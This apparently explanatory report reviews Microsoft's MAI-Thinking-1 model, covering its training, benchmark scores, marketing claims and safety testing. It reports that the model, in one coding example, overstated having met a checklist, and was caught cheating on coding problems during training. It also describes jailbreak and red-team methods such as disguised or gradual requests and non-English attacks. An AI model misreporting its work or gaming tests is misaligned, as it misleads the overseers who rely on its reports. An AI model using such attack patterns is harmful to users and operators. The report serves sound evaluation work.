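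One AIME 2025 problem is to count the triples of whole numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The weaker version counted solutions that don't exist because it relied on the false assumption that cubing merely rearranges the remainders of numbers that aren't divisible by 3. When divided by 9, the cubes of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 1, 8, 1, 8, 1 and 8. The stronger version found the rule that each such cube is one more or one less than a multiple of 9, which means three of them can never add up to a multiple of 9.

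In another example, about placing black and white chips on a grid, the stronger version found that its argument contradicted a simple case and went back to test its formula on a one-square grid.

The coding examples show a similar change but are less convincing. Given a list of required changes, the weaker version reviewed its own work and declared it complete without running the project's tests. The stronger version ran them. But the list called for type annotations, which state what kind of data a function handles, on all public methods, and the stronger version wrote that it had added them to "the key methods" and concluded only that it had met the "core requirements". Passing the existing tests showed that it hadn't broken anything they cover, but not that it had made every required change.

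Another coding pair compares attempts at two different problems, so some of the contrast may come from the problems. Microsoft also selected all the examples, so they illustrate what training can change but not how often the finished model checks its work.

### Merging the three specialists

Training three specialists let Microsoft's teams work in parallel, but customers needed one model. Microsoft collected good attempts from all three and fine-tuned a single model on the mixture four times over, rather than combining the specialists' parameters directly.

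| Source | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Coding agents and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

An average STEM example is roughly 25 times as long as one about helpfulness or safety. Microsoft found that the balance of examples mattered, and that the small share of helpfulness and safety tokens did no harm.

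A short final round of RL improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. Microsoft kept some STEM and coding problems in this round because the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning without them. Any further training for a better tone or safer answers carries the same risk, so customers who rely on the model for mathematics have reason to retest it after an update.

### Whether the preview model is the one Microsoft tested

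Microsoft's August catalogue entry gives the version as 2026-06-01, but its description of the training only partly matches the June report. Fine-tuning on "model-generated completions" fits both self-distillation and the merger, and adapting effort to the prompt fits the length penalty, which is weaker on harder problems. That penalty would teach the model to adjust its own effort, but not to follow a customer's choice between a quick and an exhaustive answer, an option Microsoft promises on its product page.

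Microsoft says in the catalogue that it compressed the model's chains of thought without reducing performance, but it describes no such step in the June technical report. It removed the length penalty in the last stage of the climb, when attempts could reach 128,000 tokens, and found that choosing the shortest attempts for self-distillation worked less well than choosing at random. Microsoft may have added the compression later, or the catalogue entry may be a loose description of the length penalty.

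The catalogue entry also says the model focuses on efficiency and agentic ability "rather than a change in architecture or scale", and that post-training "additionally expanded" its coverage of tool use and other skills. These phrases read more like notes for an update than a description of a first model. The July collection date in Microsoft's data summary also suggests that Microsoft trained the model further after announcing it.

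Other evidence points the other way. In the same summary, Microsoft gives 2 June as the model's release date and says it would release any further-trained model as a later version. Microsoft AI's updated announcement kept the June scores and didn't mention a new version. The June model card doesn't mention shortened or adaptive reasoning either, but this is weak evidence because the card leaves most technical details to the report.

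Microsoft hasn't explained the discrepancy. The preview could be the June model, or that model with some extra training under the original version number. The architecture and size match, so the June scores are still relevant, but they may not accurately reflect the performance of the service customers are buying.

The Foundry preview allows 64,000 tokens of output, while Microsoft allowed up to 256,000 in its main STEM tests. Halving the test limit to 128,000 lowered the AIME 2025 score from 97.0 to 95.0 percent, so even if the preview runs the same model, customers may see somewhat lower results on the hardest problems.

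## How well it performs

MAI-Thinking-1 is very good at competition mathematics, but on science questions and software engineering it trails most of the models Microsoft compared it with. On general tasks it is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper of the two Anthropic models in the comparison. No outside organisation seems to have published measurements of its quality, speed or token use since the public preview opened, so these conclusions rest on Microsoft's own tests from June.

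### Results on mathematics, science and code

In its technical report, Microsoft compares the model with seven others on eight public benchmarks. Two of the seven are from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI. The other four are open models from China: Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solves in a single attempt. Microsoft averaged its own model's scores over several runs, because a model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. A dash means Microsoft found no official score.

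| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | – | – | 89.9 | – | 79.6 | – | 59.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | – | – | 91.3 | – | 80.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 92.8 | – | – | 57.7 | 75.1 |
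| Kimi K2.6 | – | 96.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1 | – | – | 82.4 | 83.3 | 73.1 | – | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | – | 95.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 95.3 | 82.6 | 86.2 | – | – | 58.4 | 69.0 |

MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't come first on any of these tests. It has the higher score in 6 of the 35 possible comparisons, and four of those are against DeepSeek V3.2, which dates from December 2025. In a description attached to a picture of these results on its June product page, Microsoft wrongly states that the model "scores highest in most benchmarks". In the technical report, Microsoft correctly concedes that the model "does not lead the field".

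By Microsoft's own figures, MAI-Thinking-1 is a strong model for its size but not the strongest. Microsoft's current product page nevertheless calls it the "strongest in its weight class". Nobody outside the companies can check this claim against the Claude and GPT models, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' sizes. Kimi K2.6 is a better comparison because it is also a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion for each token. It beats MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven benchmarks for which both have scores, by between 1.9 points (AIME 2026) and 20.7 points (Terminal-Bench).

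### Mathematics

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 problems, or about 29 out of 30. Its lead over Sonnet 4.6 is 1.4 points, less than half a problem, and disappears when Microsoft halves the output limit to 128,000 tokens.

The 2025 problems are also weak evidence because they were on the web before Microsoft collected its training data, and Microsoft's filters for leaked questions are imperfect. Microsoft used AIME 2025 to track progress during reinforcement learning, too. In his Build keynote, published by Microsoft AI, Suleyman said the model had improved "without specifically targeting any of these benchmarks". Even if none of the training data was aimed at AIME, developers who watch a score for months tend to keep the changes that raise it.

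AIME 2026 is a better test because it took place in February 2026, after Microsoft had finished collecting web pages and PDFs for pre-training. The model scored 94.5 percent, less than one problem below its AIME 2025 score. Memorised answers therefore can't explain much of its ability in mathematics.

AIME has become too easy to separate the best models. The February 2026 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) are harder, and on them MAI-Thinking-1 scores 7.8 points below Kimi K2.6 and 10.3 below DeepSeek V4, but 2.3 above GLM-5.1.

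On its Foundry Labs page, Microsoft also claims a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it gives no score and doesn't say who graded the answers. The technical report lists no Olympiad result. Olympiad contestants must write full proofs, but Microsoft trained the model mostly on problems with a short final answer. The claim may be true, but Microsoft hasn't given enough evidence for it.

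### Science questions and short programs

The science results suggest that the model's mathematics scores are a poor guide to its other abilities, although Suleyman called AIME 2025, a mathematics test, "the key measure" of its general-purpose reasoning. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, mostly in the sciences, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 84.2 percent, higher than only one of its seven rivals. It trails Sonnet 4.6 by 5.7 points, or about 11 questions.

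Raising the output limit from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens didn't change this score, although it helped in mathematics. That suggests the model gets these questions wrong because it lacks some of the knowledge they require.

LiveCodeBench v6 is a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems. The model writes one program for each problem, which must pass every test within time and memory limits. MAI-Thinking-1 solves 87.7 percent, more than DeepSeek V3.2 but fewer than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. The problems date from May 2023 to April 2025, so solutions to many of them were probably public before Microsoft's cut-off for GitHub code in June 2025. The same is likely true for the other recent models. Microsoft gives no LiveCodeBench scores for the Claude models or GPT-5.4.

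### Work on real software

The three remaining benchmarks test the model as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next.

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report or request from a popular Python project. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. MAI-Thinking-1 solves 73.5 percent of the tasks. Opus 4.6 scores 7.3 percentage points higher, a difference of about 36 tasks.

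SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but is harder. Its 731 tasks often require changes to several files, and not all the projects use Python. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 52.8 percent, close to Opus 4.6 but below all five rivals that have a score.

The model does worst on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands, such as debugging, data analysis and system administration. Its score of 46.0 percent is the lowest of the eight, 13.1 points behind Sonnet 4.6 and 29.1 behind GPT-5.4. Microsoft says it didn't train the model in environments designed for terminal work, so the score reflects what the model learned from other coding tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but the low score still matters to customers who want an agent to manage servers.

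Microsoft also ignored the benchmark's time limits so that slow hardware wouldn't affect the result. If a rival's developer kept the limits, that rival's test was harder, and the real gap is larger than the table shows.

Foundry customers can match the output limits Microsoft used in these coding tests, unlike those in the mathematics tests. Microsoft limited each reply to 8,000 tokens on the two SWE-Bench tests and 32,000 on Terminal-Bench, and the preview allows 64,000. It also used the 256K context window that customers get.

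### "Toe-to-toe with Claude Opus 4.6"

Microsoft AI advertises the model as "toe-to-toe with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro". The scores on that benchmark, 52.8 and 53.4 percent, are almost the same. In the technical report, Microsoft writes more cautiously that its model "approaches" Opus.

The claim holds only for this benchmark. Opus leads by 2.8 points on AIME 2025, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19.4 on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI also writes that the model matches leading models on "key software engineering benchmarks", but it comes close to Opus on only one of the three.

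Opus 4.6 has the lowest SWE-Bench Pro score of the five other models in the table, so Microsoft's model can match it and still come last. Models with similar scores on this benchmark may differ greatly in other ways. For instance, Microsoft's much smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash scores 51 percent on it.

The 0.6-point gap between MAI-Thinking-1 and Opus amounts to about four tasks out of 731, which is far too few to show which model is better. If the tasks are a random sample of similar software problems, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

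√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.528 × 0.472/731) ≈ 0.018.

The 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors in each direction, is 52.8 ± 3.6 percent, or roughly 49 to 56. Microsoft averaged four runs, so the true interval is somewhat narrower. Averaging reduces the luck in individual attempts, but these 731 tasks could still happen to suit one model.

The difference between the two models' scores has a margin of error of about ±5.1 points if the scores are treated as independent. But both models attempted the same tasks and tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the margin. If their results differed on a fifth of the tasks, for example, it would be about ±3.2 points. With either margin, the result is compatible with a small lead for MAI-Thinking-1 or a somewhat larger one for Opus.

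The same calculation is less favorable to Microsoft against the other rivals. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 lead by 5.6 and 5.8 points, which is outside even the wider margin. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.9 points is outside the narrower one. Only DeepSeek V4, which leads by 2.6 points, is close enough to be level by both margins.

Besides sampling error, the comparison is uncertain because Microsoft took rival models' scores from their developers' model cards and announcements and didn't run those models itself. An agent's score depends partly on the program around the model, which supplies the tools, sets the limits and controls what the model reads. Microsoft used a very simple program with two tools and let the model take up to 1,000 steps. Other developers may have used different tools, limits or reasoning settings.

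It isn't clear which model this favours. A more elaborate program might have raised MAI-Thinking-1's score, but Microsoft trained the model with the same two tools it used in the SWE-Bench tests, so the set-up suited it. A company choosing between the two models should test both in its own software and on its own bugs.

### Knowledge, long documents, honesty and tools

Many developers don't publish scores for a second group of benchmarks, so Microsoft ran Sonnet 4.6 on them itself, using Sonnet's highest reasoning setting. This makes the comparison more even than the first, but it includes only one rival and Microsoft controlled the tests. The scores are out of 100.

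| Benchmark | What the model has to do | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer difficult questions on many subjects, with ten choices each | 85 | 87 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions | 31 | 29 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions that a program can check | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | Follow complex instructions, including over several turns | 85 | 86 |
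| MultiChallenge | Keep track of facts and instructions in a conversation | 53 | 57 |
| GraphWalks | Trace connections through a long list of links | 90 | 96 |
| LongBench v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions about long texts | 61 | 66 |
| CorpusQA | Answer questions that draw on many documents | 82 | 79 |
| LongFact | Write long answers whose individual claims are correct | 98 | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 88 | 88 |
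| BFCL v3 | Choose the right functions and fill in their values | 72 | 76 |
| HealthBench Professional | Continue conversations with medical experts | 35 | 38 |
| MedXpertQA | Answer specialist medical questions, with ten choices each | 43 | 49 |

MAI-Thinking-1 is ahead of Sonnet on three of these tests, level on two and behind on eight. Sonnet never leads by more than 6 points, so Microsoft's description of the models as comparable is fair.

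The low SimpleQA scores matter to anyone who plans to use either model to look up facts. MAI-Thinking-1 correctly answers fewer than a third of these deliberately difficult questions, although it does well on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. A company that needs obscure facts should give the model documents that contain them.

The two honesty tests are LongFact and TruthfulQA. On LongFact, another AI model checked each claim in the model's long answers and found about 2 in 100 unsupported. TruthfulQA uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model believes common misconceptions. Neither test measures whether the model admits when it doesn't know something. SimpleQA could help measure this, but Microsoft reports only the share of correct answers, without separating wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

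MAI-Thinking-1's biggest lead is 19 points on IFBench, which tests 58 kinds of precise constraint. Microsoft's training data covered many similar constraints, such as limits on length, required words and fixed formats. This strength should be useful to a business that needs replies in a set form. It doesn't seem to carry over to longer conversations, where the model must still follow earlier instructions and revise its work, and where it is slightly behind Sonnet.

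On the three long-document tests, the model beats Sonnet at answering questions from many documents but loses on the other two. The GraphWalks score covers only inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, half the context window, while the LongBench questions go up to 256,000.

Microsoft left a fourth long-context test, MRCR, which requires the model to count and copy particular passages from a long text, out of its main results. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60 percent at 256,000 tokens, compared with 95 percent for the best model. Microsoft considers the task artificial, and it found that 1,000 practice examples raised the score of a much smaller model of its own above 90 percent. That result is a good reason to doubt that MRCR measures general ability. But finding the third of five similar clauses in a contract is a similar task, so a customer who needs the model to do that has reason to test it first.

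The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) covers the kind of request that the bookkeeping assistant described earlier would make. It includes cases with missing functions and tasks that take several steps. Neither model is close to perfect, which is another reason for the company's own program to check the model's requests before carrying them out.

### The blind comparison with Claude

Benchmarks usually measure whether an answer is right, not whether people find it useful or pleasant to read. Microsoft therefore hired raters through Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluations, to compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The raters were native English speakers with general or professional backgrounds, and they didn't know which model had written which reply.

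The study used 1,276 tasks, all in English. About 30 percent were conversations with several turns, and the rest were single questions. Experts wrote some, and Microsoft took others from conversations with its consumer Copilot. Open questions, brainstorming and advice, and writing each made up 13 to 14 percent. Smaller groups included summaries, academic help and problem-solving.

For each task, a rater first looked for problems in each reply separately, using a search engine to check facts. The rater then compared the replies on a seven-point scale from −1.5 (MAI-Thinking-1's reply was much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

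| Result for MAI-Thinking-1 | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 49% | 43% |
| Tied | 6% | 5% |
| Lost | 45% | 52% |
| Average preference | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Conciseness and relevance | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Style and tone | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Factuality | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Instruction following | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.04 ± 0.02 |
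| Completeness | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |

The lead over Sonnet is very small. Each step on the preference scale is worth 0.5, so an average of 0.07 is about a seventh of a step. Microsoft doesn't define the ±0.06, but it is about the size of a 95 percent interval for 1,276 ratings that vary as widely as these probably did. If it is a 95 percent interval, the average is just distinguishable from zero.

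MAI-Thinking-1's 4-point lead over Sonnet is within the margin of error, which is about 5 points for 1,276 comparisons. Microsoft AI's announcement says that users "preferred" the model to Sonnet, but Microsoft's Foundry Labs page more accurately describes the two as being at parity. Opus's 9-point lead over MAI-Thinking-1 is large enough to be clear.

The preference comes from how MAI-Thinking-1 writes. In the other ratings, raters found it more concise than both Sonnet and Opus and liked its style better, but they found no clear difference from Sonnet in accuracy, completeness or how well it followed instructions. A concise style helps someone who reads many replies a day, though developers can change a model's style through instructions, so a company might lose little by choosing Sonnet and telling it to be brief.

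The study also provides little evidence about the work Microsoft is selling the model for. Microsoft excluded Copilot prompts that needed a coding environment or outside tools, so the results don't cover coding agents. They don't cover other languages either. Raters can miss an error in a clear, short reply and prefer that reply, especially on technical subjects, although the fact-checking step should have caught some of these errors.

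Conciseness in this study refers only to the reply. A reasoning model may write a very long chain of thought before a short reply, and Microsoft hasn't published how many tokens MAI-Thinking-1 uses on a typical request. Shortening the chains of thought used in training should have reduced that number.

Microsoft hasn't published a useful speed measurement either. Its product page shows a response time of 1.2 seconds and an accuracy of 98 percent, but only beside a sample reply to a customer who wants a refund. These numbers are evidently part of the illustration, since the price shown with them is a thousandth of what Microsoft charges for input.

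### How far the rivals have moved on

Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but newer versions of both were already out when the comparison appeared on 2 June. Lushbinary (2026), a software company's guide to the competing models, dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April and Claude Opus 4.8 to 28 May.

The difference was substantial. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the ranking as of 7 June, five days after Microsoft's announcement. These are the scores for four of the models:

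- Claude Opus 4.8: 61.4
- GPT-5.5: 60.2
- GPT-5.4: 56.8
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 51.5

DeepSeek V4 beats MAI-Thinking-1 on all six benchmarks where Microsoft lists scores for both. If the index measures similar abilities, MAI-Thinking-1 would probably have scored below 51.5, at least 10 points behind Opus 4.8. This estimate is rough because the index includes other tests.

By the time the public preview opened on 12 August, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI had moved on to a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna (described in DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*). Customers were therefore choosing between MAI-Thinking-1 and models at least two releases newer than those in Microsoft's table.

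The gap grew again in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database from a research group that tracks AI progress, scores each model on an index that also combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's best model from March, presumably a version of GPT-5.4, scores 159, and the company's 3 September model scores 166.

By December, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded the earlier Claude models, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, and Moonshot AI had moved from Kimi K2.6 to K3.1 Pro. Microsoft AI compared its newest coding models with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol when it announced them on 17 November, but it still advertises MAI-Thinking-1 with the June comparison.

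Opus 4.6 has aged much less in ordinary conversation. Arena (2026) ranks models by asking users to choose between two replies without knowing which models wrote them. On 22 November, Opus 4.6 had 1,537 points for software questions, compared with 1,534 for Opus 5.5 and 1,549 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In Arena's overall text ranking, Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 was 24 points. On this scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

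1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a 24-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

The Surge study is therefore probably a better guide to how MAI-Thinking-1 compares with current models in everyday chat than the benchmark table is for difficult technical work. But chat users barely distinguish Opus 4.6 from models released nine months later, which shows that preference tests are a weak measure of technical ability. MAI-Thinking-1's narrow loss to Opus in chat doesn't mean it is nearly as capable on long coding tasks, where Microsoft's own results show a much larger gap.

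## How it was made safe and what testing found

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In the company's own tests, the model does this about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these tests cover what the model writes in conversation. Microsoft has published much less about how safely the model acts as an agent. It has published no tests of whether the model deceives people or how much it could help someone make a weapon.

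### Scoring harmful answers and needless refusals

One of Microsoft's three long reinforcement learning runs covered helpfulness and safety. A program can't check whether an answer is clear, kind or safe the way it can check a sum, so Microsoft says in its technical report that it combined several graders. One is a reward model, a version of Microsoft's own model that it fine-tuned to predict the scores, from 1 to 5, that people gave to answers. AI judges grade answers against written criteria, and ordinary programs check whether answers follow simple instructions such as a word limit.

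Microsoft defines safety as giving helpful answers that comply with its policies, so a needless refusal is also a defect. Each request in the safety data has a target response. If a request is harmful, the model should refuse it, or decline the unsafe part and offer an alternative. The model should answer borderline requests, which touch on a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer.

AI judges check whether the answer breaks a policy, whether it engages with the request at the target level, and whether its tone is right. For example, an answer to someone who mentions self-harm should acknowledge the person's difficulty without moralising.

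An answer that fails the policy check gets the lowest possible reward, however good it is otherwise. Microsoft needed this rule because the reward model often rated unsafe answers favorably. In an audit, it gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8 percent of the answers that broke a policy, so simply averaging the scores could have rewarded them.

Suppose one user wants a message that will frighten a former partner into dropping a court case, and another asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The model should refuse to write the threat but explain how the first user can respond to the case. It should answer the second user, because people need this information to stay safe. Microsoft hasn't published how it weights the scores for these responses, so this example uses invented weights of 0.4 for engagement, 0.2 for style and 0.4 for the reward model. Each score is between 0 and 1.

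| Request | Answer | Breaks policy | Engagement | Style | Reward model | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Writes the message | yes | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Threat | Refuses everything, with a lecture | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Threat | Declines the threat, explains the options | no | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Cleaners | Refuses | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −1.13 |
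| Cleaners | Answers vaguely, with many warnings | no | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Cleaners | Answers clearly | no | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The gate reduces the threatening message's reward to zero. Otherwise it would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.52, more than the lecture. The model also learns that a flat refusal is not the best response, even to a harmful request.

In its June announcement, Microsoft AI says it treats unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects in the same reward and combines them according to the severity of the potential harm. The gate does this for answers to the same request, but it may do less across different requests because the advantage compares each answer only with others in its group. In the example, the threat and the needless refusal therefore get almost the same advantage, although the threat could do far more damage.

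This holds only if the safety run used the same group comparison as the mathematics training. Microsoft could also compensate by including more requests with severe consequences, but it doesn't say it did. The gate also depends on the judge, since a dangerous answer can receive a high reward if the judge misses the violation.

The same run trained the model to answer factual questions confidently only when it was likely to be right. A confident right answer earns the most, a confident wrong one loses the most, and declining to answer is neutral. A hesitant right answer earns less than a confident one, so that the model doesn't hedge everything. With invented rewards of 1 for a confident right answer, −2 for a confident wrong one and 0 for declining, confidence pays off on average only if the probability p of being right satisfies

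p − 2 × (1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above two thirds. The idea is sound, but Microsoft's published honesty tests don't show whether it worked.

### The internal safety evaluation

To test the result, Microsoft built a private evaluation from public safety benchmarks, consumer Copilot conversations with personal details removed, and prompts from outside suppliers. AI judges first classify each request by subject, sensitivity, likely intent and purpose. They also check whether the user has disguised a harmful request and, if so, identify the actual request. Microsoft runs these classifications several times and takes the majority result.

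Another judge then describes a good response to that request. If the request is harmless or its purpose is unclear, the test instead uses a fixed standard that penalises hedging and unwarranted refusals. Giving unclear requests the benefit of the doubt fits Microsoft's view that refusing legitimate requests serves no one, but it means the test can count a cautious answer to an ambiguous request as a failure.

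Microsoft reports two measures for each category of harm:

- Safety is the share of responses to highly sensitive requests that a judge scores above 3 out of 5.
- Helpfulness is the share of low-risk requests that the model answers without refusing or hedging.

A model that refused everything would score well on safety but zero on helpfulness. The eight categories are hate, self-harm, sexual content, illegal content, regulated goods, cyber harm, elections and politics, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

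Microsoft reports that MAI-Thinking-1 does better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight categories, with the largest gains in CBRN, self-harm, and elections and politics. In its discussion, Microsoft doesn't name the three categories in which its model isn't ahead, but by elimination they are among hate, cyber harm, illegal content, sexual content and regulated goods.

"Better" is also a loose term. Microsoft counts its model as better in a category if it is "above and/or to the right" of Sonnet on a chart of safety against helpfulness. Read literally, that could include a category where the model is more helpful but less safe. Microsoft plots the scores but doesn't list the numbers. The chart's axes start at 75 percent for safety and 50 percent for helpfulness, so the model presumably passes at least three quarters of the safety tests even in its worst categories.

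These percentages don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because Microsoft deliberately favoured prompts that the model passes only some of the time, which are the most useful for finding where it can improve. The comparison with Sonnet is more informative than the scores, but Microsoft wrote the policies, chose the prompts and trained its model to follow those policies, while Anthropic trained Sonnet to follow its own. Some of Sonnet's failures may be cases where the two companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

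The models score closer together on public benchmarks, which give a more neutral comparison. Both score 88 out of 100 on AIR-Bench, which tests responses to risky requests against categories from regulations and company policies. Microsoft also used two tests from CyberSecEval 4 that measure whether a model writes insecure code. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 63 and Sonnet 62 when asked for code, while MAI-Thinking-1 scores 63 and Sonnet 56 when completing existing code.

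The lead in code completion is useful, but 63 is a poor score for a model that Microsoft promotes for programming. The score appears to be the percentage of secure answers, which would mean that more than a third contained a known weakness. The prompts are designed to provoke such weaknesses, so everyday code should contain fewer of them. Developers still have good reason to run a security scan on the model's code.

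Microsoft uses its safety evaluation to decide which versions it may release. A candidate must pass a threshold on every measure and do no worse than the previous accepted version, so an improvement in one category can't offset a decline in another. Microsoft sets the thresholds in each training cycle by comparing that cycle's versions and finding the point where further safety gains would cause too many refusals or reduce quality too much. Basing the thresholds on the best tradeoffs available keeps the standard from becoming outdated as models improve. However, a version that passes is only good relative to what Microsoft can currently achieve, and may not be safe enough for a particular use.

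### Resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, usually by disguising a harmful request. Microsoft started with 2,500 harmful scenarios and turned them into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts in three groups. Simple attacks change the request in one step, combined attacks use several changes, and adaptive attacks react to the model's answers. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, taking the chart's labels in order:

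| Model | Simple | Combined | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |

Microsoft describes its model as comparable to the two Claude models, which is fair, although Opus does slightly better in every group. More important for customers, adaptive attacks succeeded more than a quarter of the time against all four models. A company that offers MAI-Thinking-1 to the public should expect a determined user to get past its refusals.

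The comparison has one flaw that may understate how well Microsoft's model resists attacks and another that may overstate it. The other companies' results include the effect of the safety filters they run around their models. Microsoft doesn't mention a filter around its own model, so the model may have matched them with less help. But Microsoft used some of the same published attack tools to create both its training data and this test, so its model was trained against these kinds of attack and may do worse against new ones.

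### What the red teams found

Fixed tests miss problems that nobody thought to include, so companies also use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft AI's own red team consisted of safety researchers and outside recruits screened for their red-teaming skill. In 15 rounds during development, they worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas. Each scenario lasted 5 to 10 turns, because a model that refuses at first may give in later.

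Microsoft found that a small number of patterns accounted for most of the successful attacks, even with different testers and versions of the model. Users typically hid the purpose of a request or approached it gradually. One prominent weakness concerned self-harm content. Microsoft added examples of the successful attacks to its training data and its safety evaluation, then tested again. Attack success fell by these amounts:

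- jailbreaks: about 44 percent
- hate and fairness: about 43 percent
- child safety: about 30 percent
- mental health: about 20 percent
- all priority areas together: about 22 percent

These are relative reductions. Overall, attacks in the priority areas still succeeded almost four fifths as often as before the fixes. Microsoft doesn't give the success rates themselves, so a 20 percent reduction could mean a fall from 50 to 40 percent or from 5 to 4 percent. That difference would matter to a company building a service for vulnerable people. The overall figure is close to the lowest of the four, so either mental health accounts for most of the attacks or other priority areas improved less.

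Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms that Microsoft doesn't name did further testing, concentrating on automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English. Microsoft calls this work independent, though the AI Red Team is independent only of the division that built the model.

Automated attacks during testing showed that the model was vulnerable to prompts that a program keeps refining until one works. In response, Microsoft generated such attacks against the model and trained it on the successful ones. Microsoft says this greatly reduced the vulnerability, to a level comparable with the best models, but gives no figures for before or after.

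Testers also found that, in six less widely supported languages, the model gave harmful answers to requests it reliably refused in English. Microsoft translated attacks into those languages and added them to the training data, which closed much of the gap. It acknowledges that safety in other such languages still needs work. Companies whose users write in these languages need their own safety tests, particularly because the internal red team worked mainly in English.

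Microsoft doesn't report what the independent testers found on code misuse or mental health. The testers may have found nothing serious, or Microsoft may have left their results out.

### What the published tests leave out

The testing gap most relevant to current customers is the model's behaviour as an agent. The internal red team did not test tool use, and the published safety tests don't measure prompt injection. Microsoft trained the model to handle conflicting instructions from the operator, developer and user, but instructions hidden in a web page are a different problem. The gap is consistent with the catalogue's warning against unsupervised agents that read untrusted content.

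Microsoft also put structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of scope for this release. These tests measure uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. The good CBRN result in the internal evaluation reflects only how well the model refuses. If someone gets past the refusals, the damage depends on what the model knows and can do.

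The published tests also don't cover deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. Microsoft's honesty benchmarks test whether answers are true, but a deceptive model could answer factual questions correctly and still hide what it had done during a task. Microsoft had some reason to test for deception, because it caught the model cheating on coding problems during training. It describes its safeguards against cheating but doesn't report how often the finished model still cheats.

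Microsoft doesn't report whether the model can tell when it is being tested. A model that can may behave better during tests than in use, which would make all its other safety results less reliable. There is no evidence that MAI-Thinking-1 does this, but Microsoft hasn't published a test that would reveal it.

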